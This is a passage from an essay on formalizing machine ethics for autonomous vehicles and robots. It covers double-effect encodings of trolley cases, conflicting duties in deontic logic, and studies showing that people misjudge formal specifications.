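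The simulations of both cases put two people on the main track instead of five. The switch case was described in 39 formulas and the footbridge case in 38, and each simulation took about a second or less. Throwing the switch met all the formalized conditions, while pushing the man failed only the condition about means.

Because the system represents intentions separately, it can distinguish two cars that do the same thing. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, each car must hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with double effect. This seems a sensible criticism of the dog-killing car's design but a strange verdict on what it did, since hitting the human would have been worse. Checking a system for compliance also requires access to its intentions, which, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord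 acknowledge, rules out a black box that only takes in data and produces actions.

| Encoding | How it identifies a means | Where intentions come from | What it requires of the numbers | Killing one to save one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERA, as Dennis and Fisher give it | But-for test | Author's list | Total utility above 0 | Impermissible |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | A human stops or slows the trolley | Author's labels | Fewer deaths than doing nothing | Program does nothing |
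| Berreby and colleagues | Chains of events | Same as means | No more deaths than it prevents | Permissible |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Delete the victim | Derived from beliefs and obligations | Net utility above 0.5 | Impermissible |

The last column assumes that the death is a side effect and that one life saved offsets one life lost. The encodings agree on the famous cases but disagree on this simpler one. The traditional wording requires the good effect to be "at least equivalent" to the bad one, which supports Berreby and colleagues' encoding.

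### Proportion and head counts

Double effect is meant to correct rules that only count deaths, but the last step in each of these encodings is still a count. Bonnemains and colleagues complain that Berreby's version of proportionality is "only based on numbers". Comparing numbers may be enough when every effect is a death or a life saved, but the traditional requirement also covers comparisons such as a death against a lost limb.

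Berreby's program counts deaths inconsistently because it compares events in pairs. Suppose that an act causes two crashes, each of which kills three people as a side effect, and prevents one crash that would have killed five. Neither crash kills more people than the act saves, so the act passes, although six people die instead of five. Describing the six victims as one group in one crash would make the act fail. When Berreby and colleagues swapped the numbers on the two tracks, the program did forbid throwing the switch, but that test involved only one group on each track.

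Bonnemains and colleagues propose two other criteria, both based on judgements about whether a single bad effect is proportional to a single good one. The "democratic" criterion requires every bad effect to be proportional to some good effect. The "elitist" criterion requires every good effect to have some bad effect that is proportional to it. For example, if Sam steals a candy, feels guilty and is punished, and only the guilt is judged proportional to getting the candy, the theft passes the elitist criterion but fails the democratic one.

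These criteria can compare different kinds of harm, but they work badly for deaths. Suppose an author lists each death separately and regards one death as proportional to one life saved. Then an act that kills a thousand people to save one passes both criteria, because each of the thousand deaths is proportional to the same saved life. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid this by treating "five people dead" as a single fact. They assume that one death is proportional to saving five lives, but that five deaths aren't proportional to saving one. The deaths are therefore counted in the assumptions, where the counting is harder to notice than it would be in the formula.

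HERA's total has the opposite fault. It is an unrestricted sum, so preventing enough headaches would justify causing a death as a side effect. The ban on using people as means doesn't rule this out.

### A value or an error

All of this work assumes that the common judgement about the footbridge is worth reproducing. *Human errors, human values*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes that assumption and describes Pereira and Saptawijaya's program as "encoding human irrationality into its logic". On this view, the two trolley cases offer the same choice between one death and five, so anyone who answers them differently has made a mistake, and a programmer who builds in the difference reproduces that mistake in the program.

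In the comments below the post, one commenter argues that we separate values from errors by deciding which cases to treat as alike. Utilitarians treat the switch and the push as alike, so they give up the intuition against pushing. People who are surer of that intuition conclude that the cases differ. Another reply is that people disagree about whether refusing to push is a value or a bug, and that the trolley problem is only one example of how hard this is to settle. The post calls for a general procedure for telling the two apart, but then suggests that everyone must first agree that only utilitarian ethics is valid, which would settle the footbridge case by assumption. As a further commenter points out, people usually test ethical systems against their judgements about cases like this one, so utilitarians can't dismiss those judgements without some other standard.

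A more conciliatory reply is that refusing to push is good policy because people who think they must do something terrible for the greater good are usually wrong. This could explain the intuition without double effect, but only if the plan is unreliable enough. If pushing the man is certain to kill him and has probability q of stopping the trolley, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − q), which is less than 5 whenever q is more than 0.2. A rule that minimizes expected deaths would therefore forbid pushing only if the plan had at least a four-in-five chance of failing, or if it had bad effects elsewhere, such as making people afraid to stand near strangers on bridges. But most people still seem to object when the plan is certain to work.

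Pereira and Saptawijaya measure success by agreement with most people's judgements, which is the right test for a model of how people think. But a common judgement can be wrong, so agreement is a weak reason for a machine to act the same way. Harris found the same weakness in the Moral Machine survey. The charge of irrationality also needs an argument, though. It isn't enough to point out that both cases involve one death and five, because the dispute is about how much that fact matters.

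It is also not always clear which judgement a programmer should reproduce. In Mikhail's research, people thought it impermissible to divert the trolley onto the loop, where the man's body stops it. Pereira and Saptawijaya also cite Michael Otsuka's remark that most moral philosophers think it permissible. Their program can give either answer, depending on which principle the programmer selects.

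## From ranking to obligation: ties, conflicts and no permitted option

The simplest way to get from a ranking of options to a duty is to require the car to take one of the best options. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, has an operator O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that". If p is a statement about what the car does, then:

- O p is true if p holds in every best option.
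- P p is true if p holds in at least one best option.
- F p is true if p holds in no best option.

Under the rule of fewest human deaths, swerving is the only best option, so it is obligatory and going straight is forbidden. If two options tie for best, each is permitted and neither is obligatory, though the car must still take one of them.

Dominance does not rank the two options in the crash case, even as equal, so what the car may do depends on the definition of "best". If "best" means "not worse than any other option", both options are best and the car may take either. If it means "at least as good as every other option", neither is best. Every statement then holds in every best option, because there are no best options in which it could fail, so everything is obligatory, including both going straight and swerving. Rankings that run in a circle have this problem under either definition.

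Standard deontic logic excludes this result with an axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted (O p → P p). In terms of possible worlds, this means there is always at least one ideal world, in which the car does everything it must. Duties that come from a single set of best options can't conflict, as long as the set isn't empty. But authors often write duties as separate axioms, and then nothing guarantees that the car can fulfil them all.

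### Two duties in one crash

Here are two plausible axioms:

- **Minimize human deaths.** If one option kills fewer humans than every other option, the car must take it.
- **Do not steer into anyone.** If swerving would kill someone, on the road or in the car, the car must not swerve.

Let S stand for "the car swerves". The derivation of a contradiction follows a pattern that *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) sets out for any two opposed duties.

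1. Swerving kills two humans and going straight kills three, so O S.
2. Swerving kills Dee, so O ¬S.
3. If the car must do one thing and must do another, it must do both (a rule called aggregation). So O(S ∧ ¬S).
4. In classical logic, any statement q follows from the contradiction S ∧ ¬S.
5. If the car must do something, it must do whatever that logically implies (a rule called inheritance). So O q.

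The statement q could be "the car reverses into a bus queue". Its negation is obligatory too, so every action is both obligatory and forbidden. If we add the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, step 1 implies that swerving is permitted, which contradicts step 2. From that contradiction a prover could derive any statement, including that nobody dies. An engineer who asks only whether the car must swerve will get a proof that it must, and may never learn that the prover could also have proved the opposite.

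### When every option is forbidden

The same two ideas can also fail without producing a contradiction. Suppose an author writes them with the predicate `impermissible` from the earlier axiom. Going straight is impermissible because it kills more humans, and swerving is impermissible because it steers people to their deaths. The car then has no permitted option, but a consistency check will still pass because `impermissible` is an ordinary predicate that can be true of every option.

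In deontic logic, the outcome depends on whether the specification includes a factual axiom that the car must either go straight or swerve. The two prohibitions together require it to do neither. If the axiom is included, this is impossible and the explosion follows. Without it, there are ideal worlds in which the car does neither, so the logic remains consistent. The Deathly Dilemma's background file contains such an axiom, but it is commented out. Adding an axiom that at least one option is permissible would turn the undetected failure into a contradiction that a prover can find before the car is on the road.

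Rules that work as filters are especially prone to leaving no permitted option. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) turn ethical principles into tests that an action plan passes or fails depending on the observed facts. A plan must pass every test, so adding a principle can remove permitted options but never restore one. The conditions of double effect can also exclude every option, as they did on the footbridge. A program that chooses from the options left after filtering needs an instruction for when none remain, and whoever writes it decides who dies in those cases.

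### Blocking the explosion

One way to stop the derivation is to allow aggregation only for actions that are jointly possible, which removes step 3. This isn't enough on its own. Let H stand for "the car sounds its horn".

1. The car must swerve, so by inheritance it must swerve or sound its horn: O(S ∨ H).
2. It must not swerve: O ¬S.
3. It can sound its horn without swerving, so the things required in steps 1 and 2 are jointly possible and aggregation applies: O((S ∨ H) ∧ ¬S).
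4. That implies sounding the horn, so O H.

The same argument works with "accelerates" in place of "sounds its horn". Yet its last two steps look like good reasoning. Wright gives the example of a man who must either fight in a war or do alternative service, and who must not fight. Everyone would conclude that he must do the service, and a logic that blocks this inference is too weak to be much use. His case differs because his duty to do one or the other didn't come from a duty to fight.

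It is therefore better to restrict inheritance, so that a duty passes on its implications only when fulfilling it is permitted. O S then passes on nothing, because the car must not swerve. This removes absurd duties such as the one about the horn, but O S and O ¬S both remain, so the car still has no usable instruction. Wright objects that this misses the point of admitting conflicts. If one law requires courts to punish killers and another forbids them to punish minors, a court trying a 15-year-old killer has to decide which law takes priority, and a logic that only keeps the contradiction from spreading doesn't help it decide.

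### Priorities and exceptions

Giving one duty priority over the other settles the matter. If minimizing deaths comes first, the car swerves, and if not steering into anyone comes first, it goes straight. But here, choosing the priority is the same as choosing the answer. If some duties are too strict to rank, the problem returns whenever every option breaks one of them. *Formal Raising* says its framework reports such cases, but the comparison function it prints moves on to the ordinary priorities when both actions break a strict rule. A programmer who relied on that function alone would get a winning action with no warning that it breaks a strict rule.

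Some systems choose priorities automatically, usually by letting the more specific rule win. Penguins are birds, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Wright thinks this is reasonable for beliefs but not for laws. Suppose killers should be punished, soldiers are killers, and soldiers should not be punished. The more specific rule would excuse every soldier, including one whose killings were war crimes. The method gives no answer in the crash case, because neither duty is a special case of the other. Some ways of minimizing deaths involve no steering, and some fatal steering doesn't minimize deaths.

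Default rules are rules that hold unless something defeats them. Answer set programming can express the two duties this way:

```
must(swerve) :- fewest_deaths(swerve), not must_not(swerve).
must_not(swerve) :- steers_into_someone(swerve), not must(swerve).
```

The word `not` before a statement means that the program can't derive it. The solver finds two consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. The car must swerve in one and must not swerve in the other, so the conflict doesn't create a contradiction from which every statement would follow.

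Deleting `not must_not(swerve)` from the first line leaves only the answer set in which the car must swerve. That edit gives one duty priority over the other, although the program contains no explicit priority. If both exceptions are kept, whoever uses the output has to choose between the two answer sets. Clingo, the solver Wright uses, stops at the first answer set by default, so a careless user could mistake one of two solutions for the only one. A program could instead act only on conclusions that appear in every answer set, but then neither duty would remain and the car would be free to swerve or not.

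Wright encodes the case of a trolley driver who must kill one person or five, using the law of murder and the defense of necessity, which can excuse someone who chooses the lesser evil. The solver returns three answer sets. All three forbid staying on course. One also forbids turning, one permits turning out of necessity, and one contains no ruling on turning. The agreement about staying on course seems accidental, because the printed facts omit the driver's prior duty to drive safely. In Wright's legal analysis, doing nothing counts as an act only if the driver had that duty, so the program never treats staying on course as an act and can't make an exception for it. Adding the duty would also produce answer sets that suspend the murder rule for staying on course.

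### Duties that apply after a wrong

A puzzle that the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984 shows that standard deontic logic can fail even when no two moral principles conflict.

1. Smith must not kill Jones.
2. If Smith does kill Jones, he must kill him gently.
3. Smith kills Jones.
4. So Smith must kill Jones gently.
5. Killing gently implies killing, so by inheritance Smith must kill Jones.

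Steps 1 and 5 conflict, although Smith has only broken one duty and become subject to another. A crash rule can produce the same conflict. Suppose the rule is that the car must swerve, but that if it goes straight anyway, it must go straight with its horn sounding. If the car then goes straight, the logic implies that it was obliged to go straight.

The usual repair is a conditional obligation, O(p | c), which means that p is obligatory given c. Smith's second duty becomes O(gentle | kill), which doesn't imply an unconditional duty to kill gently. But Smith still needs to know what to do now. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) addresses this with a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that distinguishes ideal duties from actual ones. Ideal duties depend on everything that is potentially possible for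 the agent, while actual duties depend only on what is still open to him. Neither kind can require something that is bound to happen. Once it is settled that Smith will kill, killing can't be an actual duty, because he kills in every alternative still open to him. Killing gently can be one, since he could still kill brutally. He also still has his ideal duty not to kill Jones.

The author has to decide when an option stops being open. For example, a car's program may have chosen to go straight when the crash is half a second away. If the author treats that choice as fixed, swerving no longer counts as possible and the car has no actual duty to swerve. An agent could then escape any duty by firmly resolving to break it. Conditional obligation also doesn't resolve the clash between minimizing deaths and not steering into anyone, because both duties apply before the car has broken either.

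### What a program does with a tie

If two options tie for best, the car does nothing wrong by taking either, but in a conflict it breaks a duty whatever it does. A program that reports only "no unique answer" in both cases doesn't show that somebody needs to revise a rule when there is a conflict.

The rule "no human should die" makes the crash case a tie. A typical program goes through its list of options and changes its current choice only when the next option is better, so it keeps the first of two equal options. If the programmer wrote "at least as good" instead of "better", the program chooses the second.

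| Response to the tie | List order: straight, swerve | List order: swerve, straight |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | No choice | No choice |
| Keep the first best option | Straight | Swerve |
| Keep the last best option | Swerve | Straight |
| Do nothing | Straight | Straight |

Nobody would defend the second or third row as a moral rule. Doing nothing is easier to defend, because other people can predict what the car will do, but it isn't neutral. Wright considers a trolley driver who could turn onto an empty side track but instead lets the trolley kill five people. A murder charge seems appropriate, because the driver had a duty to drive safely. A manufacturer that programs its cars to stay in lane whenever options tie has at least as much control as that driver.

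*Formal Raising* reports ties, which is most useful before the car is sold, when engineers can run the rule on thousands of imagined crashes and decide how to handle the ties they find. They will still miss some. In those cases, a random choice would at least give both groups an equal chance, unlike a choice that depends on the order in which the options happen to be listed.

### Testing a moral theory with a prover

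Axioms with several kinds of duty are hard to check for consistency just by reading them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do this by translating deontic logic into higher-order logic. Each operator becomes a function on sets of possible worlds, so existing higher-order provers can reason about duties.

Their test case is an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. An agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. She needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so she must regard them as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. Because her claim rests only on her being an agent, she must accept that every agent has the same right. The proof assistant Isabelle verifies the whole argument in under a second on a laptop. The program Nitpick, which searches for small examples that satisfy a set of axioms, found one with a single individual and two possible worlds,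 so the axioms are consistent.

Trying to build the proof also exposed premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that if an agent regards something as necessarily good, she ought to pursue it where possible. Another amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" to "ought implies *ought to* can", so that whatever ought to be the case ought also to be possible. A third defines interference and seems too strong, because it implies that somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is no longer possible. If a falling tree made Ann's survival impossible, the premise would imply that someone had interfered with her.

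*Automated Kantian Ethics* applies similar tools to Kant's formula of universal law, which permits people to act only on principles they could at the same time will everyone to follow. Singh's formalization was inconsistent unless it excluded principles whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Such principles have no practical use, but a prover could have used one to derive any statement.

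A consistency check on general axioms can miss the conflicts that matter in a crash. The rules "minimize deaths" and "don't steer into anyone" are consistent in a world where swerving never kills, and a model finder will return such a world. In Wright's legal example, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. The two laws conflict only when someone puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Similarly, a model of Gewirth's axioms with one individual doesn't test the case where five people have equal rights to well-being and a car must kill some of them. Testers have to add the facts of particular cases and check again.

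### Duties derived from a universal law

Olson's 2026 logic attaches permission, prohibition and obligation to an act done for a purpose, rather than to the act alone. The program models a world in which everyone with that purpose acts the same way, and checks whether the agent could consistently will both that world and her own plan. The plan is permissible if no contradiction follows, and impermissible otherwise.

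In one of the three worked proofs, Karli wants to get travel money from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The background facts are that somebody else also wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. If everyone with Karli's purpose made false promises, nobody would believe them, so her promise wouldn't get her the money. This contradicts her plan's assumption that it would, so the program derives, without any axiom against lying, that the plan is impermissible. The other two proofs reject murdering a rival for a job and gaining more leisure by never helping anyone.

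This improves on writing "do not lie" and "do not kill" as axioms, but the verdicts depend on the background facts. If whoever writes the rules leaves out the fact about when people believe promises, the contradiction disappears and lying to Jan becomes permissible.

The definition of obligation causes more trouble. Doing something for a purpose is obligatory if refraining from it for the same purpose is impermissible. Olson therefore derives from the proof about leisure that Karli must help someone, but the formula requires her to help someone *in order to have leisure time*, which is not the duty Kant had in mind.

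The two crash duties reappear under the same definition. Going straight in order to keep deaths to a minimum can't work, because going straight kills more people. The logic requires a rational agent to regard her act as a cause of her purpose, so a plan that is known to fail is contradictory and so impermissible. Swerving in order to keep deaths to a minimum is therefore obligatory. By the same reasoning, so is going straight in order not to steer anyone to their death. The car can't do both. The printed rules don't include aggregation, which would combine the two duties into a single impossible one, so the conflict doesn't make everything obligatory. But the logic has no way to choose between the two duties.

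The logic uses Kant's distinction between perfect duties, such as never making false promises, and imperfect duties, such as helping people sometimes. Wright gives a good reason not to settle conflicts by always ranking perfect duties first. Someone who passes a drowning child on the way to lunch should save the child, even though that means breaking a promise to meet a friend.

### Letting public law decide

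Wright argues that a programmer shouldn't be resolving these conflicts. The argument uses Kant's distinction between duties of right, which a state may enforce, and duties of ethics, which it may not. When people disagree about their duties to one another, they wrong each other if each enforces a private opinion. They need a common authority to settle what everyone owes, and its decisions take priority over individual ethical judgement. On this view, nobody may push the man off the footbridge, because the law already gives him a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, while the duty to rescue the five is only ethical.

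The trolley driver's case is harder because the driver has a legal duty not to kill the one and a legal duty not to kill the five. Kant held that duties can't conflict, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Wright reads this as a requirement for a just legal system, not as a description of actual laws, which can conflict, as the stop sign shows. Nobody could consent to a state that punishes people whatever they do, so a legislature or court must remove the conflict. Courts can't avoid this by refusing to hear such cases, because that would in effect allow drivers to kill whomever they choose.

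On this view, different places may reasonably adopt different answers, provided they follow fair procedures and respect basic rights. Suppose five people are illegally crossing a highway, and a self-driving car can avoid them only by hitting a motorcyclist. If manufacturers must pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to hit the motorcyclist, since one death costs less than five. If victims who were at fault receive no compensation, manufacturers will program it to hit the five. Wright considers both rules enforceable.

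The argument that private companies shouldn't settle such conflicts on their own authority is persuasive. The highway example is less so, because the two states decided who should pay after accidents, not whom a car should kill. Manufacturers worked out the cheapest victims from those rules. A legislature that did decide whom a car should kill would need reasons, which would have to come from the kind of ethical argument that Wright wants to keep out of the machine.

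Public law can also leave a conflict unsettled for a long time. Wright notes that necessity probably wouldn't excuse the trolley driver in most American states and that Wisconsin reduces the charge from murder to manslaughter, while the commentary on a widely used model code favors allowing the defense. Until a court rules, the car needs a fallback, and Wright accepts that a separate ethical system might provide one. Germany's section 1e similarly doesn't specify whether a car may kill Dee and Eve to save Ann, Bea and Cass.

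## Checking that a rule says what was meant

A legislature could decide whether a car may kill two people to save three pedestrians, and an engineer could still encode its decision wrongly. A theorem prover won't detect the error, because it works only from the formulas. Verification won't either, because it checks whether the car conforms to its specification, and the car may conform perfectly to a wrong one. Finding the error takes validation, which checks whether the specification matches what people wanted. Validation is harder to automate, because writing down what people wanted in a form a computer can use produces another specification, which may also be wrong.

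### What model checkers proved about a robot and an aircraft

Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that shares a space with a person and some dangerous objects. If the person seems to be heading for danger, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept her. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a program called the governor ranks them by Asimov's laws. The first law forbids harming humans or letting them come to harm, the second requires obedience, and the third requires the robot to protect itself, with earlier laws taking priority over later ones.

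For the model checking, the researchers kept the governor and replaced everything around it with an artificial environment that supplied two or three candidate tasks, with every possible combination of comparisons between them. Under the first law, for example, one task was better than another if it kept the person further from danger. Either of two tasks could be better, or they could be equally good. If each of the three laws has its own comparisons, there are 27 combinations for two tasks and up to 19,683 for three. The model checker confirmed, for instance, that the governor chose a task that violated the third law only when every other task violated the first or second.

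Testing a real robot could hardly have covered so many combinations. But the proof assumes that the comparisons are true. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will stop in time, the governor can choose the wrong task and still satisfy the proved property. The proof also gives no reason to adopt Asimov's laws, which Dennis and Fisher used as a test code despite the laws' "obvious shortcomings".

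The uncrewed aircraft from the earlier discussion of broken principles went through a wider range of checks. Dennis, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, describes three ways of varying its situation:

- **Anonymous plans.** The plans had no content except the principles they violated. The model checker tried every combination of violations and confirmed that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan.
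- **Fixed plans, varying availability.** Each landing site had fixed consequences, and the model checker varied which sites were available. The aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.
- **Fixed plans, varying success.** The sites and their consequences stayed the same, but a plan could succeed or fail.

The check with anonymous plans tests whether the program follows its ranking, so it is verification. The check that varied the available sites is closer to validation, because the researchers already knew which landing they wanted in each case.

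Even so, that check relied on the labels they had given the sites. In the version that Dennis and Fisher describe, a landing near overhead power lines could damage objects on the ground, "possibly other aircraft", but it is labelled only as damage to property. A landing on an empty road has the same label, so the policy ranks the two equally. Someone who thinks that another aircraft might have people in it would want a different label. Model checking can't show that one is needed, because the model describes the power lines only by their label.

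Dennis also reports that a person walking towards a hole doesn't fall in if the robot can always find a safe path to her when it believes she is in danger. The main assumption is part of this result, so readers can question it. The researchers also used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of a fall.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's best example of a failed specification is their own. They were developing a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate, and it used the five conditions of double effect to decide what was permissible. In the example there is a fire, and it is dark. These are the causal mechanisms:

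```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity. People being safe has a utility of 10, and everything else has a utility of 0. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house.

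The house should turn on the lights and start the evacuation, for a total utility of 10 − 1 = 9. No other option makes anyone safe. But the lights being on counts as a bad consequence, and it causes the good one, because people can't see to leave without the lights. Double effect forbids this, so the house didn't evacuate anyone. Dennis and Fisher admit that they hadn't fully grasped the conditions when they wrote the model.

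They discuss only the condition about means. Their printed model, which they describe as simplified, also breaks two of the others:

| Condition | Lights and evacuation at night |
|---|---|
| 1. The actions' own utilities aren't negative | Met |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Broken: `lights_on` is intended and has utility −1 |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Broken: `people_leave_house` has utility 0, and `people_are_safe` isn't on the list of intentions |
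| 4. No bad consequence causes a good one | Broken: `lights_on` causes `people_are_safe` |
| 5. The total utility is positive | Met (9) |

Condition 3 would forbid the evacuation even in daylight. At night the house has no permissible option, because only turning on the lights, attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing all fail to produce a positive total. The house then needs a fallback rule to determine what it does, and double effect doesn't supply one.

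The original team couldn't agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then applies to the electricity use, which doesn't help anyone to see, so the plan no longer violates condition 4. This isn't enough in the printed model, because condition 3 still fails until someone adds `people_are_safe` to the intentions. Condition 2 also fails if the program uses Dennis and Fisher's formula instead of their looser wording, because `lights_on` now has a utility of zero.

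Dennis's version of the model also assigns a utility of −1 to people leaving the house. If leaving is still an intended consequence, the house can't evacuate people in daylight either, because leaving is a bad means to safety.

A system can be faulty even if its stakeholders, the people it affects, have approved its values, although some people argue that such approval makes it correct by construction. If the residents had read this model before the house was built, they would probably have agreed that electricity costs a little, that safety matters far more and that nobody should use a harm as a means. They would have had no reason to object to any single line, because the fault appears only when the −1 is combined with a condition that ignores size. A cautious resident might have asked for safety to count for 1,000 instead of 10, which would have changed nothing.

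A crash rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a car can avoid three pedestrians by turning sharply into an empty lane. An engineer gives the sharp turn a utility of −0.1 because passengers find it briefly unpleasant. The turn has negative utility and is the means of saving the pedestrians, so condition 4 forbids it and the car kills all three.

### Whether people can read a formal rule

Stakeholders' approval of a rule would be better evidence that it says what was meant if they could work out what it implies by reading it. Researchers often claim that people can interpret formal rules, but they seldom test the claim. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

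They ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some recruited from research groups in formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "stay at least two squares from the opponent for the first ten seconds". Each specification constrained the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plans that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

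The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading them would expect to score 50 per cent, slightly more than the average participant.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they missed this more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is dangerous when checking a crash rule, because the rule can give the right answer in the first case that comes to mind and the wrong one in another.

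The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods did help, but the 13 people most familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The task was new to everyone, and professionals with more practice and more at stake might do better. Judging every possible plan is also harder than judging one. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues reanalysed, students and researchers did better when they only had to judge whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried active learning in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), but in their subtitle they still call the logic tricky "even when showing your work".

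*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the same bias among 86 Python programmers. Language models wrote the assertions, which were short conditions that a function's output should satisfy. Participants judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

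In one of the paper's examples, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The generated assertion contains a small error. It requires that, if the function returns "true", two *different* numbers in the list are that close, so it rejects the correct answer for a list that contains the number 2 twice. The mistake resembles the sum over dead humans that came to 1 because the program had merged equal entries. The assertion also accepts every wrong answer of "false", because it only checks answers of "true".

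In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, plain-language comments next to the assertions gave no overall benefit. Programmers with inaccurate or incomplete comments made more errors than those with accurate ones, and were more confident than those with no comment. This casts some doubt on a more encouraging result in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), in which 25 practitioners, mostly software developers, rated their understanding of requirements derived from regulations. Explanations raised the average rating from 3.29 to 4.17, and confidence in acting on the requirements from 2.44 to 3.42. These ratings measure how well people thought they understood, and the experiment showed that people could feel more confident and still be wrong.

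### From sentences to formulas

People could write a rule in English and have a language model translate it into logic, instead of reading formulas. Many people might want a crash rule to include "Never kill a child to save adults." A translator could turn this sentence into the priority for children, so that any option that kills fewer children is better, or into a ban on using a child's death as a means. In the crash case, the first translation forbids swerving, but the second doesn't, because Eve's death does nothing to save the pedestrians. Both translations can pass a type check and a consistency check.

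It is hard to measure how often language models change the meaning of a rule, because this requires a correct translation for comparison. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that only the user can provide one, since programmers can test code against a specification but have nothing similar to test the specification against. An error rate for sorting functions might also be a poor guide to moral rules, which are often ambiguous in English. Kaufman and Murali's experiment shows what a plausible mistranslation looks like and that people often approve one, but its assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show how often newer models make errors.

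*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) accepts that the user must check the translation, and proposes a formal language close enough to English for non-programmers to read. Users would no longer have to learn unfamiliar symbols, but Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English than with formulas, so much of the difficulty may lie in working out what a rule implies.

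*Formal Raising*, which ranks actions by the principles they break, suggests a similar division of labor. A language model would turn policy documents into candidate properties. Other programs would check their syntax, look for contradictions and redundant properties, and test whether anything could satisfy them. Human experts would approve the result. The automatic checks are useful, but both translations of the sentence about children could pass them. The experts would have to notice the difference, and the experiments suggest they might not.

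Another approach is to keep the rules in a restricted form of English from the start. SLEEC rules, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, have a default followed by exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of them for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation center. One of the rules, in paraphrase, is:

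```
IF the patient isn't exercising
  THEN wait a minute and display the next exercise
UNLESS the patient fell short of the planned repetitions
  IN WHICH CASE offer encouragement
UNLESS the robot has already given encouragement
  IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how the patient wants to go on
UNLESS the exercises have caused a physical problem
  IN WHICH CASE suspend the session and call the nurse
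```

A nurse with no training in logic could read this, but she might not know what happens if a patient gets hurt before the robot has encouraged him. De Sanctis and colleagues say that the last true condition takes priority, which would mean that the robot alerts the nurse at once. But they also say that the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient. If so, when an injured patient stops early, the robot would first encourage him to finish his repetitions. And if he is in pain but keeps exercising, the rule doesn't apply. They do say that the robot's ordinary program, rather than these rules, should handle severe problems.

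The order of the exceptions would matter just as much in a crash rule:

```
IF a fatal crash is unavoidable THEN stay in lane
UNLESS swerving kills fewer humans IN WHICH CASE swerve
UNLESS there is a child in the car IN WHICH CASE stay in lane
```

If the last true condition takes priority, the car stays in lane and kills Ann, Bea and Cass. If the author swaps the two exceptions, the car swerves. With the original order, the car would stay in lane even if all three pedestrians were children, killing three children to spare one, which she probably didn't intend.

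De Sanctis and colleagues also built an enforcer, a program that monitors the running robot and corrects behavior that breaks the rules. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it kept the robot within its rules with very little delay. People can add or remove rules without rebuilding the system, which makes a bad rule easier to fix. But the enforcer will also reliably make the robot follow a mistaken rule until someone notices the mistake.

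### When the symbols are wrong

Suppose an author has proved that her car always puts children first, but the camera classifies Eve, a child, as an adult. The program counts no dead children whether or not the car swerves, and two dead adults if it swerves compared with three if it doesn't. The car therefore swerves and kills Eve, whom the rule was meant to protect. Each step follows from the axioms, but the proof only covers people to whom the predicate `child` applies, and in this crash the predicate doesn't apply to Eve.

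Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If 95 of every 100 pedestrians are adults, a detector that labels everybody as an adult is right 95 per cent of the time but never recognizes a child. A designer who uses age in a rule therefore needs separate error rates for children and adults, measured in the conditions where crashes happen, such as darkness and rain.

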